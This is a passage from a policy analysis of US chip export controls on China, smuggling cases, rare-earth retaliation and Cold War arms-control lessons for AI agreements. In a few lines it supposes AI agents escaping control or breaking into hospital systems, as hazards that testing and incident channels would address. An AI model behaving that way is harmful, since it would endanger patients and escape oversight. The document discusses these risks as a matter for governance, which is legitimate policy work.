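At 40 percent of top speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly a ninth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. A company that kept renting them could match the estimate for Kimi K2.5 in less than eight months, but would need more than 50 years to match the estimate for Grok 4. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek has done, could roughly halve these times. The threshold would therefore let a company train a modest model but not a frontier one.

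A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work across several sites, because data centres that pool their computing power count as one. BIS also now says that a 2023 rule has always covered any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. For example, a Chinese company that rents 700 of an operator's 10,000 H100s is under both limits. If it rents 700 of 1,000, it is still below the TPP threshold, but the operator's supplier needs a licence under the 2023 rule.

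Chip sellers must now check who rents chips from their customers. If a data centre refuses to show who owns the companies renting its chips, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for computing used only to recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping app can keep renting chips to recommend products. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review.

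BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). American companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

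BIS repealed the January 2025 diffusion rule, which it had never enforced. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips without limit, and China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. The repeal also ended the rule's export controls on the weights of advanced closed models.

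The new rule may be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company selling computing power is not exporting anything to its user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over rentals. The House passed it in January 2026. A data centre operator in Malaysia could cite both the advice and BIS's support for the bill in court.

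### Evidence on smuggling and enforcement

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In under four months, 140,000 H100s in one place could match the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Nobody can tell how many of the chips went to leading developers.

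More recent cases suggest that advanced chips still get through. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia B300s were found in a data centre that China Telecom uses. These chips are much faster than anything China may legally buy.

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That would buy up to 400,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, though spending on servers and newer chips would reduce the number.

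EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. In November 2026, House Democrats were still asking whether officials had halted the investigation. The Justice Department has not publicly alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

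The case shows how slow enforcement can be. In two years, Chinese developers can train several generations of models on diverted chips. The case also shows why rentals and smuggling are hard to separate, since a company that legally owns chips in Malaysia can rent them to a Chinese customer or ship them to one.

Locating chips by how quickly they respond to servers in known places could help catch smugglers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur could respond to a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, in roughly three milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds. But this would not detect someone renting the chip remotely, because the chip would still be in Kuala Lumpur. BIS depends on customer records to detect rentals.

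### Have the controls held China back?

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and export controls are one reason. Chinese factories would have trailed Nvidia's suppliers anyway, but without the controls Chinese companies could have bought more chips from Nvidia.

The effect on models is smaller. The title of China Daily's *US curbs have limited impact on tech firms* (2026) sums up the Chinese view, and Kimi K2.5 appears to support it, since training it probably took only a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. Supporters of the controls could reply that the two best-known Chinese successes depended on American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s from before the 2023 update, and Moonshot used servers in Thailand for Kimi K3, if the White House is right. These models show that the controls had gaps, but not that China can keep up without American hardware.

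The new rule should provide a better test, because many rentals will need a licence from February 2027. If the rule halved a Chinese developer's compute, IFP's estimate of what compute is worth implies that the American lead over that developer would eventually grow by about three months. The effect would be smaller if the developer rented little or could rent from operators who ignored the rule.

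Chinese companies have been slow to buy the chips they are allowed to buy. Bessent said on November 20 that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes has reported that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but companies do not have to buy the chips they are approved for.

Bessent's explanation is plausible, but a company that could rent newer chips in Thailand also had little reason to buy H200s. If orders rise once renting becomes harder, the rentals were probably part of the reason orders were low. If orders stay low, the Chinese government's wish for self-sufficiency is the better explanation, and further offers of chips would have little value in negotiations.

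### Could the controls make AI safer?

Supporters say chip export controls allow more time for safety work. But the controls do not require any American company to use the time this way, and a company could just as easily use three more months to build a more capable model.

The controls could also preserve leverage, as McGuire and Salib argue, because a government can offer to relax a control it still has. Such an offer works only if the other side believes it will last. American policy has changed direction repeatedly. BIS wrote the diffusion rule and never enforced it, opened H200 sales in January 2026 and tightened the rules on rentals in November. Trump then said on November 20, without briefing his own officials, that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", EconoTimes reports. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that a promise about chips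 would survive the next dispute.

The controls may help a future agreement most by making chips easier to count. The monthly reports for the five countries must include each chip's model, TPP, quantity, buyer and destination. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors would need similar records to check a compute cap.

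But the records belong to the United States and describe other countries' chips. China could not check them, and they don't cover computing power inside the United States, which has most of the world's total. They would become part of a verification system only if the US government shared them and accepted similar reporting about American companies.

### How the controls could make cooperation harder

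The US government has openly said that its chip export controls are meant to hold China back. When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on chipmaking, its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said the purpose was to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips. American officials justify this by citing the danger of Chinese weapons and cyberattacks. But to an official in Beijing, the country proposing talks on AI safety is still trying to stop China from building AI.

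China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" the day after the November rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. It also said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. But Xi met Trump two days later, so the damage to diplomacy was limited, at least at first.

Tracking technology adds to the suspicion. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A tracking feature for catching smugglers could thus make China less willing to accept a similar feature for verifying compliance with a treaty.

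Critics also argue the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. A company that cannot count on American chips has a reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve. This is probably true to some extent. But China pursued its own chip industry long before 2022, and the weak demand for H200s suggests it now wants independence even when it can buy American chips. Removing the controls might slow that effort but probably would not end it.

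**A Chinese chip supply would be harder to monitor** than one from Taiwan, because inspectors would need access to factories in China. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Huawei would have to produce more than 25 times as much to match Nvidia's output in 2026, so this is a problem for later years. It could become serious when an agreement on superintelligence mattered most.

The November rule may make monitoring worse sooner. Outsiders can observe Chinese computing most easily when it runs on rented chips abroad, such as in Malaysia. The operator knows who the customer is, can measure how much power the job uses and can disconnect the customer within minutes. The operator can do none of this if the customer moves its work to Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia chips in China. For safety alone, letting Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips abroad under supervision could be better than selling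 them chips, but American policy in 2026 has moved towards sales and against rentals.

BIS could reply that an operator whose income comes from Chinese customers has little reason to watch them closely, and that few operators did so before the rule. That is a good reason to require supervision, but a weaker one to block supervised rentals, which BIS can still approve because it reviews each licence application individually.

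### Rare earths and other countermeasures

China's strongest response involves rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. It has also responded with other minerals. On December 3, 2024, a day after BIS announced its new limits on chipmaking, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

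In April 2025, China began to require licences for seven rare earths after Trump raised tariffs. The larger confrontation began on September 30, when BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of. Nine days later, China announced that it would control foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths and review the use of those minerals in advanced chips case by case. The controls on foreign products were much like American controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

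Trump and Xi settled the dispute a few weeks later. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists an extension of the U.S. suspension.

American officials therefore already trade export controls for something they want. In this case China's threat to American factories worked much faster than any argument about AI. Both governments probably learned that controls work, which could encourage them to prepare more. The United States has a reason to find other sources of rare earths, just as China has a reason to make its own chips, and each will lose leverage as the other succeeds.

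In VOA's account, China's foreign ministry responded to the November 2026 rule by warning that China would take "necessary measures", but did not name them. China could restrict rare earths again, investigate American companies or discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. Any of these could disrupt the AI dialogue, which is part of the trade talks. Bessent's department also wrote the new chip rule, with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

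### Should chips be traded for safety commitments?

The argument for easing chip controls in exchange for Chinese limits on dangerous AI is that China wants computing power and the United States wants those limits. Few other American concessions would be worth as much to a Chinese developer. The trade would also answer the Chinese complaint that American safety proposals keep China behind, since China would gain computing power by accepting limits.

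The main argument against trading chips for a promise to test models carefully is that the chips are valuable as soon as they arrive, while the promise is hard to check and easy to abandon. With 100,000 H200s, a developer could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about five months. If China broke the promise after a year, the United States could stop further sales but could not take the chips back.

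Trading chips for commitments might also weaken the commitments. Chinese regulators have their own reasons to stop agents from breaking into hospitals. If the United States offered chips for this work, those regulators would have a reason to delay it until the chips arrived. Sheehan's objection to putting chips on the agenda is similar. The concern applies most strongly to tests and incident reports, which require little of China.

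Renting avoids some of these problems. Suppose BIS allowed a Chinese developer to rent 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for a year. In return, the developer would have to let outside experts test its models for loss of control and report any escapes. If it stopped complying, the data center operator could cut off its access the same day. But the developer would keep every model it had already trained. In that year, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 40 times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5. The developer could also run its riskiest experiments on chips in China, where the conditions would not apply.

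Such a licence would make sense only if the safety gain justified a much stronger Chinese model. Ordinary testing almost certainly would not justify one, but a limit that both countries accepted on their most dangerous research might, because a cap on what the chips could do would also limit what China gained from them. The United States would then have less reason to deny China the chips.

So it makes little sense for the United States to offer chips in exchange for talks and voluntary safety work, but it could reasonably offer them as part of a binding agreement. Inspectors would first need to show that they could detect violations. The United States could then relax its controls in stages, allowing chip rentals before sales. China might refuse to wait, or might prefer Huawei's chips to a supply that American officials could cut off. In that case, the United States would have to offer a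 limit on its own AI development instead.

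## Why is trust low, and what have earlier rivals managed to agree?

Suppose the United States and China each promised to stop a dangerous line of AI research. Chinese officials would ask whether the American government was sincere, whether even a sincere government could control its companies' agents, and whether the evidence that the work had stopped was reliable. Each government has given the other reasons for all these doubts. Cold War rivals had similar doubts but still reached agreements that did not depend on every kind of trust at once.

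### Hacking that both sides deny

In December 2024 the White House said that the Chinese hacking operation Salt Typhoon had breached a ninth telecommunications company (Fortune, 2024). A Chinese embassy spokesperson had already called the allegations "disinformation" and told the United States to stop its own cyberattacks (Klepper, 2024).

Another operation, Volt Typhoon, targeted ports, water utilities and airports, where hackers could do great damage in a war. China's foreign ministry blamed an international ransomware group, according to The Nightly's *Chinese hackers breach US wiretap systems and broadband network*. But Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials acknowledged the attacks at a secret meeting that December and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous, and the people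 who described them were anonymous. If the Americans at the meeting understood the remarks correctly, the public denial was false, and they would have good reason to doubt China if it said an AI attack was an accident.

China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre that keeps China's standard time. The Associated Press's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports that the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not publish it, and that the US embassy did not immediately comment. Outsiders cannot check the claim, but it is plausible, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed in 2014 that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network.

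The two countries have tried to agree on limits before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Three years later a senior NSA official said China was breaking the agreement, and China denied it. The pledge included no way to settle such a dispute.

### Copied answers and stolen files

On distillation, the American and Chinese governments disagree less about what happened than about whether it was wrong. On September 8, 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called this copying "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.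 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed the American models each company had used and described how it disguised its requests.

China's foreign and commerce ministries gave different answers the next day. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said she had not read the reports. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) points out that the foreign ministry did not respond to the allegations about particular companies. The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common practice. It said some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese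 companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Reuters confirmed that the practice is widespread by reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, for a report NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but the main American developers' terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

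Officials had discussed the problem privately in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of this copying could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by Reuters. An agreed definition of theft would have been more useful than more accusations, because each side could have tested particular cases against it.

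In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked with two companies in China. He allegedly copied more than 2,000 pages, according to the Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The judge later dismissed the charges of economic espionage, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to a year in prison. The case therefore shows that a Google employee stole secrets, but not that Beijing asked him to. The Justice Department has appealed against the dismissal. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Ding, and China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*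 (2026).

### Secrecy and closed doors

In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security", without defining the phrase. It tightened its state secrets law a year later. The government says every country has the right to protect itself by law, but a Chinese engineer cannot be sure it is legal to tell an American visitor about a failed safety test.

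American policy has also discouraged contact. Under the China Initiative, which began in 2018, the Justice Department looked for economic espionage, including at universities. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in 2022. It said it had found no bias in the prosecutions but conceded that the initiative had created a harmful perception of it.

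The United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research. American officials said it would not support critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. In May 2025 the United States announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, and China called the policy discriminatory. Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

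Some contact between American and Chinese researchers continues. In March 2026, researchers from the American group Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for frontier AI, according to an essay in China Focus. The essay argues that such research survived the freeze between governments because private foundations can pay for it, whereas climate cooperation depended on presidents and shrank when Trump withdrew his support.

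### Taiwan and the unanswered calls

China regards Taiwan as its territory and American arms sales to the island as interference. The United States says it opposes any attempt to change Taiwan's status by force. China has repeatedly shown its anger over Taiwan by cutting off talks that might help in a crisis. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several kinds of military talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks and blamed American arms sales. American officials saw this as giving up a safety measure to make a political point. China replied that the United States had destroyed the conditions for dialogue.

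Existing phone lines have failed too. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. China blamed a sudden turn by the American plane, while the United States blamed reckless flying by the Chinese pilot. China held the crew for 11 days.

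In February 2023 an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, which the United States called a spy craft and China called a stray weather balloon. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Some Chinese strategists also fear that a hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

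This would be a serious problem for an AI incident channel, which is most useful when relations are bad. The risk may be smaller here because the strongest AI agents are American, so China would often be the one asking for an explanation. But a Chinese official might still hesitate to admit that a Chinese AI agent had broken into an American hospital's systems.

Military contact has improved recently. Global Times' *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders’ meeting* (2026) describes the first in-person meeting between the Chinese commander responsible for the Taiwan Strait and his American counterpart, in Canada around the start of September. On November 2 and 3, officers and officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communication, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two militaries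 had promised a memorandum on this subject in September, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* notes that the American side gave no details of any specific agreement.

### Promises that change with the president

Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. By June his administration had renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". According to China Focus, the US and China also swapped positions on global AI governance between 2023 and 2025.

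Chinese negotiators have seen the United States abandon agreements that China had also joined. Trump withdrew from both the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after Obama had joined them. American voters are entitled to change their government's policy, but a Chinese official who gives something up today in return for an American promise about 2030 runs the risk that the next president may not keep it.

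Policy can also shift within one administration. The Straits Times reports that officials in Beijing blame the latest chip controls on divisions in Trump's government, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the improvement in relations. The Senate could make a promise harder to abandon by approving it as a treaty, but that takes two-thirds of the senators present, and a president can still withdraw.

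### What four Cold War precedents needed

The United States and the Soviet Union had at least as many reasons for distrust. They dealt with it in different ways:

| Precedent | Trust in intentions | Confidence in competence | Confidence in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Little, since neither navy wanted accidents | High: captains had to obey the rules | Crews saw each incident themselves |
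| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Little | Some: each side had to account for its missiles | High: inspectors visited bases and a factory |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Very high | Some: each government had to control its laboratories | Needed, but the treaty did not provide it |
| Pugwash conferences (from 1957) | Some trust in individual scientists | High: participants had to know the subject | Little, because the talks limited no weapons |

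### Rules for ships and rules for agents

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Each side's crews also aimed guns at the other's ships and flew low over them. These encounters could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required captains to keep clear of each other. It did not limit the size of either navy. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones credits simple rules and discreet meetings between naval professionals.

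The agreement worked much less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Contact without detailed rules is not enough either. China and the United States signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, three years before the collision near Hainan, but did not add detailed rules for encounters until 2014. Their navies reviewed those rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

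For AI, the equivalent would be a short list of rules for tests, such as keeping agents off the open internet, and a yearly private meeting to review what went wrong. The main difficulty is that no American official commands the engineers at OpenAI the way an admiral commands a captain. Agents are also harder to identify than warships, which fly flags and can be photographed. An agent leaves only server addresses and passwords, so investigators may need days to learn which country it came from, let alone which company. These meetings, like the incident channel, would therefore depend on domestic reporting rules.

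### Missiles stay where inspectors count them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, including 1,846 Soviet ones. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and sites, which inspectors checked. At first each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors named a site after they arrived in the country, and the host country had nine hours to get them there.

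American inspectors were also stationed at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official American history by Joseph Harahan, describes the early period. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. Inspectors used X-rays to tell the two apart without opening the missile. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah.

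Soviet leaders had rejected inspection as spying for decades, so it helped that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it. The Americans then dropped their demand to inspect any place at any time, partly because Soviet inspectors could have used the same right at American defence companies. AI companies would have even more to protect, because a spy who stole a model's weights would have the whole product.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019. China had never joined, and American officials cited its missiles as another reason to leave. The treaty had worked because inspections provided evidence of compliance, but it did not survive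 a new compliance dispute that began after they ended.

A total ban made it easier to count missiles, since even one SS-20 outside an agreed site was a violation. AI models are much harder to count. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, and a government that deleted its copy in front of inspectors could keep another on a disk in a safe. A missile's range is also easy to define, while a model's score depends on the test and on how hard the testers try.

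Chips resemble missiles more than software does, because nobody can copy them over a network and inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. But the plant that inspectors watched at Votkinsk made weapons, whereas the same chip can train a weapon-design model one day and run a shopping app the next. Counting chips would show the most computing a country could do, but not how it used the chips.

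### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the programme operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian work on medicines and vaccines, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military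 was responsible.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme like his own. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991. The lack of evidence hid the Soviet violation from the Americans and left Soviet officials free to assume that everyone cheated.

Countries spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the text in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheaters and would put security and companies' secrets at risk. The complaints procedure has done no better. In 2022 Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted in the Security Council to investigate.

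Of the four precedents, the convention covers the technology most like AI. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, just as a coding model can repair software or attack it, and private companies own much of the equipment in both fields. Microbes also copy themselves, so inspectors would learn little from counting vials. A red line on AI capabilities would repeat the convention's main weakness if there were no way to check compliance.

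Large training runs are easier to detect than biological weapons because a weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building. Once training ends, this advantage is lost, since a small group can run the finished model. Negotiators could therefore use missile inspection as a guide for limiting training, but a treaty against misuse of existing models would face much the same detection problem as the Biological Weapons Convention.

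### What scientists could say that diplomats could not

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in a village in Nova Scotia for the first Pugwash conference. One of them, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, came from China. The meeting was private and the scientists did not formally speak for their governments, though Soviet participants needed official approval.

In 1962 American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake sensors that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer inspectors on Soviet soil. That December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a few of these stations and offered two or three inspections a year, but President John F. Kennedy's government wanted at least seven. The scientists had found a useful method but could not get their governments to agree on it, so the treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except underground ones,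 since each side could detect the others from a distance.

Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that meetings like these also helped persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences would fuel the arms race. In 1967 Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending such systems as a way to save lives, but five years later the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty to limit them. American negotiators and the cost of the systems also played a part, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed. The scientists' influence depended on Soviet participants who had access to the leadership.

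Scientific contact can spread false information too. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and blamed meat for the Sverdlovsk deaths, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found their account plausible. It took evidence from the city to correct the mistake. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team there that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had worked or lived in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

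AI scientists could follow the example of the sealed sensors by designing equipment that checks a training run without revealing the model. But they would find it harder to talk freely than the physicists at Pugwash did, because many of the best-informed researchers work for companies, hold shares in them and have signed agreements to keep their methods secret. The physicists had to protect their governments' secrets, but they were not competing for customers. A useful meeting today would need permission from the companies as well as visas from both governments.
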